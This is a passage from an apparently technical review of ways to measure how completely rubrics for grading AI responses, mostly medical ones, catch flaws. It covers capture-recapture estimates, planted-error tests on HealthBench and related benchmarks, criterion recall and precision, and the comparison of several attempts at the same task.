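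Specialization can cause the opposite error. If A is a pharmacist who mainly checks doses and B is a nurse who mainly checks whether patients will understand the reply, their lists may barely overlap even if each has found nearly every flaw in their own area. The formula would then predict many unseen flaws that don't exist. Choosing experts from different fields is still sensible because together they find more flaws, but the overlap between their lists is a less reliable guide to how many flaws remain.

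More lists help somewhat. With three or more, the standard assumption is weaker than full independence, according to Dulce Rubio and colleagues. It allows pairs of experts to tend to notice the same flaws, as long as no further interaction involves all the experts at once. More experts would also give a better guess about the unseen flaws. With four, one could compare how often the criteria catch flaws listed by all four, by three, by two and by only one, and see whether the rate keeps falling.

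Epidemiologists have a neater solution, which Doerfler and colleagues use to count cancer recurrences. One of their lists comes from reviewing the medical records of a random sample of patients from a registry. Because chance determines who is in the sample, this list is independent of the other by design. Flaws have no registry to sample from, so the closest equivalent would be to choose some responses at random and have a panel review them exhaustively, with plenty of time and access to references. This would work only if the panel found practically every flaw in those responses.

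### Evidence from software inspection

Software engineers have tested the formula in cases where they already knew the number of defects. In a software inspection, several people separately read a document or piece of code and list its defects, much as experts would list flaws in a response. Briand and colleagues used data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Six to eight people inspected each version of a document, so the researchers could form every possible team of two or more and compare each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

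The estimates were usually too low. With two inspectors, the method equivalent to the Lincoln-Petersen formula had a median error of −45 percent, and with three the corresponding error was −34 percent. Briand and colleagues considered a typical error of more than 20 percent too large for practical use, and concluded that no method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended the jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others and uses the number of inspectors who found each defect.

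Briand and colleagues tried to correct the estimates for teams of two and three by scaling each one up by the typical error on the other documents. This didn't work, because the size of the error varied from document to document. Estimates that were far too low stayed too low, while those that had been nearly right became too high.

A simulation suggests that the estimates are low partly because some defects are harder to find than others. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated documents with 30 defects and varied how many were hard to find. In one set of runs, each inspector had a 45 percent chance of finding an easy defect and a 5 percent chance of finding a hard one. The median error of the Lincoln-Petersen formula was −3 percent when all the defects were easy, −33 percent when a third were hard, and −60 percent when two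 thirds were hard. The simulated inspectors worked independently, so shared training could not have caused these errors.

The low estimates can still be useful for some decisions. El-Emam and Laitenberger also tested whether a team could use the estimates to decide correctly when to inspect a document again. Using the Chapman estimator led to better decisions than the common practice of never inspecting again, because an estimate can be far off and still fall on the right side of a threshold. Similarly, a rough total might be enough to decide that a rubric needs more criteria, even if it is too inaccurate to publish as a coverage figure.

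If the total in the worked example were 45 percent too low, as Briand and colleagues found for two inspectors, the responses would contain about 360 flaws instead of 200, and the physicians would have missed about 200 of them. Coverage could then be from 27 to 82 percent, depending on how many of the missed flaws the criteria catch. If they catch 51 percent of them, the same rate as before, coverage is 55 percent, slightly below the earlier estimate of 58 percent. If they catch only a quarter, coverage is 41 percent. The catch rate for missed flaws therefore matters more than their exact number, and it can't be estimated from the overlap between the lists.

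This research has influenced practice less than its volume would suggest. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most of the software studies evaluated estimators, usually recommending the jackknife, and that reports of using estimators on real projects were still needed.

### Evidence from usability testing

Usability researchers usually don't know how many problems a product has, so they can't check an estimated total against the real one. Instead, they have measured how much evaluators' lists differ. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyze the same four videotaped test sessions. Together the evaluators found 93 problems. Of these, 20 percent were found by all four evaluators and 46 percent by only one. A single evaluator would have missed many of the problems.

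Experience does not remove these differences. The nine professionals who analyzed one set of sessions for Hertzum and colleagues each found, on average, 33 percent of the problems that the group reported. The ten who analyzed the other set averaged 32 percent. The true average is lower for any group that missed a problem, because these percentages leave out problems that nobody in the group reported.

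The professionals were better at finding severe problems. Of the problems that at least one participant considered critical or serious, they reported an average of 50 percent in one set and 40 percent in the other. If the same is true of flaws in AI responses, the unseen ones are milder on average, and they matter less to coverage weighted by severity than to a simple count. But part of this difference may be an artifact. A problem counted as severe if any participant rated it critical or serious, so a problem reported by nine people had nine times as many chances to qualify as a problem reported by one.

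Low agreement is also a problem with model-written text. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people highlighted errors in the same summaries, one marking 176 passages and the other 154. The overlap between their highlights, measured by F1 (1 if they are identical, 0 if they share nothing), was 0.20 under a strict matching rule and 0.34 under a lenient one. Some of the mismatch may reflect where each person started and ended a highlight rather than which errors they noticed, which is another reason to have experts explain each flaw as well as quote it.

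The two physicians in the worked example are not unusually inconsistent. They share 60 of 160 distinct flaws, or 38 percent, and Hornbæk and Frøkjær report agreement of about 40 percent among their evaluators. Two experts are enough to show that a rubric has gaps and give examples, but the usability and software results make it hard to justify using only two to estimate how many flaws the experts missed. That probably takes at least four experts, along with separate estimates for easy and subtle flaws.

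### The nearest published practice

No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on a rubric for AI responses. Some developers ask experts what a rubric lacks, but only to improve the rubric, not to measure its coverage.

The largest such effort is probably *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which built rubrics for 7,034 medical questions. For each question, GPT-5.1 received two candidate answers and the majority preference of three physicians, then drafted 7 to 20 criteria. A physician flagged incorrect criteria, clarified ambiguous ones, and identified clinically relevant checks that were missing. Another physician audited the changes, and if the two disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. About 75 percent of the rubric sets passed after one round, 15 percent needed two and 9 percent needed three.

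The number of these rounds doesn't measure coverage, because a round may have corrected a wrong criterion, clarified an unclear one or added a missing one. Even a rubric that passed after one round may have gained several criteria in that round. Both physicians also worked from the same draft, which probably drew their attention to the criteria already in it, so their agreement is weak evidence that no others were missing. For the same reason, two experts who have seen the rubric are less likely to list flaws independently.

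The physicians also had little time. Lyu and colleagues report that 111 physicians spent a total of 632 hours on the work, at a cost of $15,173. That averages a little over five minutes per rubric set, split between at least two people. This may be enough to notice an obvious omission, but it leaves little time to look for subtle ones.

A different approach derives the rubric from experts' complaints. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses the comments that reviewers attach to particular passages of a draft. A language model infers an initial rubric from a set of these comments. Another model then tries to predict what a reviewer wrote about a passage, given the rubric and the passage but not the comment. A judge model scores the prediction from 0 to 10 on how well it captures the same concern at the same level of detail. If the reviewer raised a concern that the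 rubric lacks, the method adds a criterion. It can also split broad criteria, merge redundant ones, and clarify when a criterion applies.

Because the comments come before the rubric, the rubric cannot have influenced what the reviewers noticed. Yoshida and colleagues also set aside a fifth of the documents for a final test. Comments on those documents that the model fails to predict may reveal concerns still missing from the rubric.

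The results depend heavily on where the comments came from. Averaged over nine tasks, the prediction score rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.93 with the refined one. But only two of the tasks used comments from real reviewers. On student essays, the score rose from 7.98 to 8.71, and on research proposals from 3.00 to 3.42, a gain no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For the other seven tasks, a language model wrote the documents, and the comments came from an existing rubric. The largest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43, was on one of these, a cybersecurity task. Criteria are presumably easier to recover from comments that were based on a written list of criteria.

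The prediction score doesn't measure coverage either. The model always receives the passage that the reviewer commented on, so it has to describe the flaw but not find it. A low score may mean that the rubric lacks the reviewer's concern, or that the prediction was too vague or added unrelated criticism. The essay scores also show that a model can predict many comments without a rubric. Researchers could still use this kind of data for a simple coverage study by treating each comment on the reserved documents as a flaw, removing the invalid ones, and having people match the rest to the criteria.

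Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to running the full procedure. If two physicians each spent 15 minutes on each of 200 responses, listing the flaws would take 100 hours. That would cost $2,400 at the $24 an hour Lyu and colleagues paid, or $4,800 with four physicians. Checking, rating and matching the flaws would add to the cost, but the total would probably still be well below the $15,173 they spent on physicians' time.

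## Planting known errors to see whether the score falls

With a planted error, the tester doesn't have to rely on experts to notice it. The tester copies a response, puts one known error in the copy, and has the same grader score both versions against the same rubric. The altered copy should score lower. If it doesn't, the rubric and grader together failed to detect the error.

The ibuprofen sentence in the warfarin example is an error of this kind, and it leaves response A's score unchanged at 0.81. The rest of the text is identical, so a difference in style or general quality can't be hiding the error's effect on the score.

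Programmers have long used a similar method, called mutation testing, in which they insert faults into a program and check whether its tests fail. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to rubrics, treating the response as the program and the criteria as the tests.

### Earlier tests with planted errors

The first large tests of this kind examined graders, not rubrics. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues altered answers written by GPT-4-Turbo to produce 2,400 test cases for *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024). Of these, 1,884 contained one of 22 kinds of error, such as a wrong number or a missing fact, and 516 had only harmless changes. On average, the five models tested as graders missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. A general scoring guide did not help. When GPT-4-Turbo graded answers with planted factual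 errors, it left 54 percent of the scores unchanged without the guide and 73 percent with it.

The harmless changes served as a control. When Llama 3 70B had a correct answer for comparison, it gave a perfect score to at most 5 percent of the answers with errors, but also to only 13 percent of the harmlessly altered answers. Because it marked down most answers of both kinds, the low rate for answers with errors is weak evidence that it detected the errors.

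In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to test rubrics written for individual prompts. GPT-4.1 made one clinically significant change to a good response, such as deleting a warning sign. The best of their automatically generated rubrics scored the original higher in 38.2 percent of pairs and gave both responses the same score in the other 61.8 percent. According to Farrow and colleagues, the model that planted these errors had instructions to contradict the rubric under test. Such errors are a weak test of whether a rubric catches mistakes its author did not foresee.

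### How Farrow and colleagues planted errors

Farrow and colleagues planted errors without reference to the criteria. They drew up a list of 13 error types from published studies of medical language models and revised it with a panel of clinicians. OpenAI's o3 then answered questions from the benchmarks HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, and LiveMedBench, which uses medical cases from the internet.

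Two models independently judged which error types could apply to each response, since a response that mentions no drug can't have a dosage error. If both agreed on a type, a third model rewrote the response with one error of that type and changed as little else as possible. A program then checked that the edit stayed within set limits, such as at most six changed tokens (words or pieces of words) for a dosage error. A language model checked that the intended error was present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or management, and that the text still read fluently. If an altered response failed either check, the researchers allowed one more attempt before discarding it.

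This produced 6,344 pairs of original and altered responses. The work, including several follow-up experiments on HealthBench, cost $1,136 in hosted-model fees.

Five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and one pharmacist reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Two reviewers saw each pair, with the changed passage highlighted, and judged whether the error could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered yes in 80.3 percent of the 234 reviews. In one pair, the altered response recommended aspirin for a child with an ear infection, and both reviewers recognized the danger.

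The two reviewers of each pair agreed 69.2 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned four types of error: fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and unnecessary urgency. For example, an invented study that supports a true claim may or may not change what a patient does. When those four types were excluded, the reviewers agreed 84 percent of the time.

### The paired AUROC

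A pair is a win if the original scores higher, a tie if the scores are equal, and a loss if the altered response scores higher. Farrow and colleagues summarize these outcomes with the paired AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which counts each tie as half a win:

$$\text{paired AUROC} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means the original always scores higher, and 0.5 means the scores distinguish the two versions no better than chance. The table below lists five invented errors in response A, which scores 0.81 on the warfarin rubric.

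| Error planted in response A | New score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a double dose in place of leaving out the missed one | −0.19 | Win |
| Omits the advice to report the missed dose to the clinic | 0.50 | Win |
| Adds that ibuprofen is safe | 0.81 | Tie |
| Adds an invented study showing that missed doses are harmless | 0.81 | Tie |
| Adds that one missed dose often causes bleeding, and lists signs that call for urgent care | 1.00 | Loss |

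The last error raises the score because the false warning satisfies the criterion on signs of bleeding. With two wins and two ties in five pairs, the paired AUROC is (2 + 1)/5, or 0.60. The rubric penalized two of the five errors, which is 40 percent, not 60 percent. One win and four ties would also give 0.60, so the AUROC is easier to interpret alongside the rates of wins, ties and losses.

The AUROC also doesn't measure how far the score falls. A fatal error that lowers the score by one point counts as a win, just like one that lowers it by ten. *RubricsTree* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating personal health assistants, uses both a detection rate and a mean penalty, which is the average relative fall in the score. Its tests degrade the information about the user rather than the response itself, but the same two measures would suit planted errors.

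### Results on three benchmarks

Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Wins | Ties | Losses | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Even the 31.1 percent for HealthBench probably overstates how often the planted error lowered the score. Graders are inconsistent, and they can produce a win or a loss by accidentally changing their verdict on an unrelated criterion. If these accidents are equally likely in either direction, they produce about as many wins as losses. Subtracting the losses from the wins leaves about 20 percent of pairs in which the error itself lowered the score. This correction is rough because some losses are real effects of the error, as with the false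 warning about bleeding.

HealthBench Professional is barely better than chance, probably in part because it averages 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench. The main model judge used by Dixit and Hosseini also flagged 29.6 percent of HealthBench Professional's criteria as bundling several requirements and 65.4 percent as misaligned or too rigid.

More criteria do not necessarily solve the problem. Within HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no better AUROC. The additional criteria broke ties, but often in favor of the response with the error. The original response won 88 percent of untied pairs in the group of questions with the fewest criteria and 68 percent in the group with the most.

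### Which errors escape

The rubric penalized more than half of the errors in only three of the 13 types. The table gives the results for HealthBench and two other figures from Farrow and colleagues: how often a question had no relevant criterion, and how often the clinical reviewers judged that type of error to matter.

| Type of planted error | Wins | No relevant criterion | Reviews judging that it matters |
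|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 24% | 100% |
| Recommends a treatment that contradicts the evidence | 60.5% | 45% | 94% |
| Recommends a treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 47% | 94% |
| Urges immediate care without need | 46.6% | 47% | 72% |
| Omits a critical step | 33.6% | 35% | 94% |
| Gives the wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 41% | 78% |
| Overgeneralizes a finding | 20.3% | 64% | 67% |
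| Gives the wrong dose or schedule | 19.9% | 72% | 100% |
| Adds an unsupported diagnosis | 19.0% | 80% | 72% |
| Fabricates evidence | 18.8% | 95% | 50% |
| Expresses unwarranted confidence | 17.8% | 79% | 67% |
| Gives the wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 88% | 100% |
| Fails to seek needed information (6 pairs only) | 0% | 33% | 56% |

Wrong doses and thresholds are the most worrying errors. Every review of them found that they could change the patient's care, yet the rubric penalized fewer than one in five.

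To find out why errors went undetected, Farrow and colleagues had three language models judge whether each criterion addressed the content the error had changed. They left out HealthBench's 34 general criteria, which recur across many questions. By majority vote, 66 percent of the planted errors had no relevant criterion among those written for the question. Most of the undetected errors therefore seem to result from gaps in the rubric.

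Rubric writers can anticipate some errors more easily than others. A physician writing criteria for a question about chest pain will probably include one about urgency. But to catch a wrong blood pressure target, the physician would have to state the exact target, and do the same for every other number a response might include. Additions, such as an invented study or an extra diagnosis, are even harder to anticipate because a response could add almost anything.

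A relevant criterion doesn't guarantee a penalty. Of the questions with a planted omission, 65 percent had a relevant criterion, but the score fell in only about a third of the pairs. "Relevant" here means only that the criterion was on the same subject, so some of these criteria may not have required the missing step. In other cases, the grader may have given credit for the removed step.

### A controlled test of fact-checking criteria

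In another experiment, Farrow and colleagues kept the errors fixed and varied the rubrics. They used 490 pairs from MedHallu, which has a correct answer and a plausible false one for each medical question. One rubric applied the same 12 general criteria, such as medical accuracy, to every question. The RubricHub method generated an average of about 29 criteria per question, most of them about particular facts.

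With the general rubric, the result depended heavily on the grader. The paired AUROC was 0.583 with the small model Qwen3-14B and 0.794 with GPT-4.1. With RubricHub's rubrics, it was 0.785 with Qwen3-14B and 0.826 with GPT-4.1. A specific criterion supplies the fact to check, so the grader needs less medical knowledge.

The researchers then removed the fact-checking criteria, which made up 79 percent of RubricHub's criteria for the 195 hardest pairs. Ties rose from 3.6 to 39 percent, and the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662. Some of the extra ties must come from having far fewer criteria. But among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, the fact-checking ones were about twice as likely as the others to separate the correct answer from the false one.

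These results are more favorable than a rubric's author could expect in practice, because RubricHub's rubrics were based on the same research abstract that supplied the correct answer. Their criteria therefore often contained the facts needed to reject the false answer. Even so, the false answer scored higher in 19 percent of the hardest pairs.

### Attempted repairs

One possible fix for rubrics that miss known types of error is to add a criterion for each type. Farrow and colleagues did this for all 13 types, with a penalty of 7 points each. The new criteria caught 90.6 percent of fabricated evidence, 86.4 percent of unnecessary urgency and 61.8 percent of treatment errors. They caught only 30.8 percent of dosage errors, 16.7 percent of threshold errors and 2.2 percent of omissions, because naming a type of error does not give the grader the right dose or the missing step.

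The grader's success in detecting fabricated evidence was also partly misleading. The researchers replaced the invented study in 30 of the altered responses with a real one published after 2024. The grader still flagged 29 of them as fabricated, sometimes on the grounds that the study's date was in the future. When the replacements were real studies from before 2024, it flagged 8 out of 10. Used as a training reward, this criterion would discourage a model from citing real research. The criterion for failing to seek information had a different problem, since it penalized about 45 percent of the original responses.

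Another repair lets the grader use outside evidence. In a test on 380 HealthBench pairs with tied scores, GPT-4.1 split each response into claims, searched Google for each one, and judged whether the results supported it. The planted error appeared among the extracted claims in 88.7 percent of cases, and the grader flagged it as unsupported in 87.5 percent of those, so it caught about 78 percent overall. It did well on wrong doses and fabricated evidence, which fixed criteria usually miss.

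However, the same procedure flagged claims in 55.3 percent of the original responses. Nobody had verified those responses, so some flags may have been correct. If most were false alarms, penalizing each flagged claim would lower the scores of many sound responses. Searching for every claim is also expensive. Farrow and colleagues tried a more thorough system that uses a medical library, but it produced about 170 claims per response, more than they could afford to check.

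Yang, Zhang and colleagues repair each rubric separately. A language model first compared 1,000 pairs of real responses and turned the defects of the worse response in each pair into 201 instructions for planting errors. For a new prompt, their method plants suitable errors in a reference response and revises the rubric if the score falls too little. In one example, a tahini recipe altered to claim falsely that toasting removes all the oil from sesame seeds still scored 100. The revised rubric added a criterion against false claims about tahini, which lowered the altered recipe's score to 87.5.

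The test of a rubric was the share of response pairs in which the better response got the higher score. In the experiment that compared versions of the method, revising the rubrics raised this share from 47.9 to 51.8 percent. When a model invented the errors for each prompt instead of using defects from real responses, the share was 44.2 percent, lower than with the original rubric, so unrealistic planted errors can evidently make a rubric worse.

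### Ties caused by the grader

Some ties may come from grader error instead of gaps in the rubric. In an extreme example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and left the responses unchanged. The verdicts should have reversed too, but the grader reversed only 16.8 percent of its verdicts for one set of responses and 32.2 percent for another. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted increasing amounts of factual error in answers to general questions and found that language models used as judges did not detect it reliably.

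Farrow and colleagues therefore had two more models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, regrade 2,039 HealthBench pairs. These pairs have the same o3 responses as before, but a different model planted the errors.

| Grader | Wins | Ties | Losses | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.656 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.619 |

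Grader error clearly accounts for some of the ties, because grading with Gemini instead of GPT-4.1 produced 9 percentage points more wins without more losses. The difference was largest for unsupported extra diagnoses, where the AUROC was 0.512 with GPT-4.1 and 0.780 with Gemini. Few questions had a specific criterion for that type of error, so Gemini was presumably better at applying the general criteria.

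Still, ties were the most common outcome with every grader, and none of the three penalized most of the errors. Most errors also had no relevant criterion, so a better grader alone would probably not solve the problem. This evidence is only partial, because all three graders are language models and may share some blind spots.

### How far planted errors resemble real ones

The original responses averaged only 0.61 on HealthBench, so they had already failed many criteria. If a response already fails a criterion, planting another error that the criterion covers does not lower its score. The original and altered versions then tie, and the test understates the rubric's coverage. A tester could avoid this by planting errors only in responses that experts have checked and that meet the relevant criteria.

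Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7 percent of the model-written programs for students' work, but the models' errors were neater and less varied. Two kinds of logical bug accounted for 68 percent of them, while 28 percent of the students' programs had errors categorized as "Other". If the same is true in medicine, a planted error can look convincing to a clinician and still be unrepresentative. It is hard to know which way this biases the results, because a neat error may be easier for a grader to spot, but a natural error may affect several parts of a response and so cause it to fail more criteria.

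The choice of error types strongly affects the overall win rate. Fabricated evidence makes up 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs, while advice to wait when the patient needs care makes up 55. These numbers reflect how often each type of error could fit into a response and pass the checks, not how often models make it. If the test had included only the three types that the rubric usually penalized, the win rate would have been about 62 percent. With only wrong doses, wrong thresholds, extra diagnoses and fabricated evidence, it would have been about 18 percent.

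The detection rates for individual flaw types are therefore more useful than the overall rate, which doesn't estimate flaw coverage for real responses. If experts' lists of natural flaws showed how often each type occurs, a tester could weight the rates by frequency and severity to roughly estimate effective coverage for those types.

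## Comparing a rubric with other criteria and with differences between responses

Listing flaws takes experts many hours, and a test with planted errors covers only the kinds of error the tester thought to plant. Comparing the rubric with another expert's criteria for the same prompt takes less work.

### Criterion recall and precision

Criterion recall, the share of a reference rubric's criteria found in the tested rubric, has a companion called criterion precision, which is the share of the tested rubric's criteria that match something in the reference. If $R$ is the set of criteria in the reference and $T$ is the set in the tested rubric, then

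$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\{r \in R : \text{some } c \in T \text{ matches } r\}|}{|R|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\{c \in T : c \text{ matches some } r \in R\}|}{|T|}$$

Low recall suggests that the tested rubric has gaps. Low precision is harder to interpret, because an unmatched criterion may be irrelevant or may be a good one missing from the reference. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) labels the unmatched share of a model-written rubric "hallucinations". That seems too harsh, since a criterion on signs of bleeding is sensible even if another physician left it out.

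Both figures depend on how the rubric writers divide their requirements into criteria. Suppose a second physician writes a reference rubric for the warfarin question. It requires a response to tell the patient to skip the missed dose and take the next one on time, to suggest telling the clinic, and to warn against ibuprofen, aspirin and naproxen. The original four-criterion rubric covers everything except the warning about painkillers. In the table, a reference criterion counts as found only if a single criterion in the tested rubric contains all of it.

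| How the authors divide the same demands | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Both rubrics put the skipped dose and the next dose in one criterion | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Only the reference splits them into two | 3/4 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Only the tested rubric splits them into two | 1/3 = 33% | 1/5 = 20% |
| The reference splits them, and also has a separate criterion for each painkiller | 3/6 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |

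Recall ranges from 33 to 75 percent although neither rubric's demands ever change.

The same thing happens with real rubrics, and it can reverse a comparison. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of rubrics for spreadsheet tasks with requirements that a model extracted from the benchmark's automatic checker. The paper's own method produced one set, and a model wrote the other, simpler set from only the task and the input file. In a 12-task pilot, where the reference listed every cell and its expected value, the paper's rubrics had a recall of 0.15 to 0.17 and the simpler ones 0.085. When the reference instead had one requirement for each correction the task needed, and no values, the simpler rubrics scored higher across 238 tasks, at 57 percent compared with 46 percent.

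### What counts as a match

Someone must also decide how similar two criteria have to be to count as a match. One rubric might require a response to state a company's debt ratio, while another requires it to state that the ratio is 4.2. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured recall under a loose rule, which matches two criteria if they make the same demand, and a strict rule, which also requires the same expected value. The table shows the results for three methods of generating rubrics, tested against the expert rubrics of BigFinanceBench, a set of financial research questions.

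| Method | Recall, same demand | Recall, same demand and value |
|---|---|---|
| Qworld, which expands a question into scenarios and perspectives | 91.8% | 24.1% |
| FinAutoRubric, which researches each expected value | 77.7% | 60.8% |
| A single request to a model | 65.1% | 32.5% |

Qworld has the highest recall of the three methods under the loose rule and the lowest under the strict one. The strict rule is a better guide to how the rubrics work in practice. When Lee and colleagues used each method's rubrics to rank eight models' responses, Qworld's rankings agreed least with those from the expert rubrics. If a criterion requires a figure but doesn't state it, the grader has to find the right answer. General criteria caught so few of the wrong doses that Farrow and colleagues planted for the same reason.

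Recall also depends on the judge, usually a language model, that decides which criteria match. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models compare the same generated rubrics with expert ones. Recall was 52 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and 42 percent with Llama 3.1 405B. That 10-point difference was larger than the gain from the improved method they were testing, which raised recall by 5 points with one judge and 2 with the other. Recall figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

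### Criteria never generated and criteria ranked too low

A model-written rubric can lack a criterion because the model never generated it or because a later step discarded it. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) separates these two causes on due-diligence tasks, in which a reviewer checks contracts and finances before a deal. The tasks come from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work with expert-written rubrics. The researchers developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, each with 5 to 17 source documents and a reference rubric of 58 to 73 criteria. One reference criterion requires the summary to give the total contract value of $43.2 million.

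The method searches the documents in several ways without seeing the reference. One process proposes criteria freely. Others go through the contract provisions one by one, follow each company or person across documents, or start from stated facts and check whether the analysis should reflect them. A final process adds missing figures and dates to the criteria the others proposed. Together they produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, with an average recall of 0.876.

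Nobody wants to grade with 400 criteria, so the method ranks them and keeps the best. With 60 criteria, about as many as the experts wrote, recall fell to 0.349. To find out whether 60 was simply too few, Karkehabadi and colleagues also selected criteria with the reference in view, at each step taking the candidate that matched the most reference criteria not yet matched. This selection reached the full 0.876 with 60 criteria. It is useless for writing new rubrics, because it needs the expert's rubric, but it shows how much the ranking lost:

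$$\underbrace{1 - 0.349}_{\text{missing from the 60}} = \underbrace{(1 - 0.876)}_{\text{never generated: } 0.124} + \underbrace{(0.876 - 0.349)}_{\text{ranked too low: } 0.527}$$

About four fifths of the missing criteria were already in the candidate pool. The ranking scores each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbors in the pool, so a criterion that the model repeated in many forms ranks high, and several versions of it can make the final list. An important criterion that came up only once ranks low.

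The experiments also suggest that adding a different method can find criteria that a model would otherwise never generate. Adding a new way of searching the documents raised recall by 6 to 10 points, while generating more criteria in the existing ways raised it by at most 1.5. On the two tasks with complete results for both, recall was 0.895 for the pool alone and 0.829 for a rubric from a single request to the same model. Combining them raised recall to 0.934, because each had missed requirements that the other found.

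The exact numbers are uncertain because the test covered only four tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol both generated the criteria and judged which ones matched, with no human check. The gap between 0.349 and 0.876 is better supported, because both figures are based on the same judge's verdicts and the gap appeared on every task.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Hasanbeig and colleagues look for gaps in a rubric by comparing several attempts at one task, so they don't need a reference rubric. In their invented example, a user asks for a Total column on one sheet of a sales workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. The rubric requires a column labeled Total, correct sums, and no changes to other sheets. One attempt fills the column with formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as fixed values. Both meet all three criteria, but if the user later corrects a sales figure, only the totals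 calculated by formulas will update. This difference matters to the user and no criterion covers it, so the rubric is incomplete.

RubricCraft automates this comparison. Models attempt the task, and a grader applies every criterion to every attempt, citing evidence for each verdict. Another model looks for material differences between attempts that did not affect the scores, and another revises the rubric, for instance by requiring totals to be live formulas. The grader then applies the revised rubric. This method resembles flaw coverage more than criterion recall does, because it starts from what real attempts got wrong. It also reveals flaws that the rubric's author might not have imagined.

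It works only if the attempts differ. If every attempt had pasted in numbers, there would be no difference to notice, and the rubric would have looked complete. Suppose each attempt has a given flaw with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ attempts include at least one with the flaw and one without it is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With three attempts, the chance that some have a flaw and others don't is 75 percent if the flaw occurs in half of all attempts, 27 percent if it occurs in nine in ten, and 14 percent if it occurs in one in twenty. More attempts raise this chance for common and rare flaws, but not for a flaw that every attempt has. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but real models' mistakes are not, because the models learn from similar data. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore recommend varying the models and their settings, and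 note that uniformly strong attempts are nearly as uninformative as uniformly weak ones.

RubricCraft was tested on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, using workbooks from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. A workbook counted as wrong if fewer than 80 percent of the cells that should have changed matched the benchmark's reference solution. The grader passed 29.5 percent of the 312 wrong workbooks when it used RubricCraft's rubrics, and 42.6 percent when it used rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and input file.

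RubricCraft built these rubrics with only one attempt per task, so this improvement is not evidence that comparing attempts finds gaps. Its first drafts, before any repair, did about as well as the final versions. Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the gain to a better prompt for writing rubrics and to the writer's access to the differences between the input file and the reference solution.

A separate experiment tested the idea better by repairing the first drafts using workbooks from all three models. It changed 29 rubrics, 20 of them on tasks where the single attempt had revealed no problem. On 27 tasks with repairs, the rubrics' coverage of the benchmark's required corrections rose from 38.5 to 48.6 percent. Reviewer agents audited 19 of the 20 repairs that only the varied attempts had prompted, and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 regressions and 4 neutral.

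Some regressions came from mistakes that all three models shared. When every attempt fails a criterion, the rubric may be unfair or the attempts may all be wrong. RubricCraft sometimes revised the rubric to accept a shared mistake. On the affected tasks, the grader passed 61 percent of GPT-6 Astra's 19 wrong workbooks with the repaired rubrics, up from 11 percent with the originals. Part of this increase is legitimate, because the reference solution used to define "wrong" was sometimes wrong itself. The experiment used the same workbooks to repair the rubrics and to test them, so it doesn't show how well the repairs would work on new attempts.

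### Looking for defects in the rubric's text

The simplest check would need only the prompt and the rubric, without a reference or responses. Aich and colleagues used RIFT, their taxonomy of nine types of rubric failure, including missing criteria, to test whether such a check is possible. They made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks, covering eight of the nine failure types. They deleted criteria, merged pairs of criteria into one, or replaced a requirement with something easy to fake, such as including a keyword.

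They then calculated 17 measurements for each rubric. For example, GPT-5.5 played five experts who voted on whether each criterion was essential to the task. A simple classifier used the changes in these measurements to identify the type of damage correctly in 75.0 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 read the rubrics and named the damage correctly in 56.7 percent. The comparison favors the classifier because it used the differences between each damaged rubric and its intact original, while Claude saw only one version.

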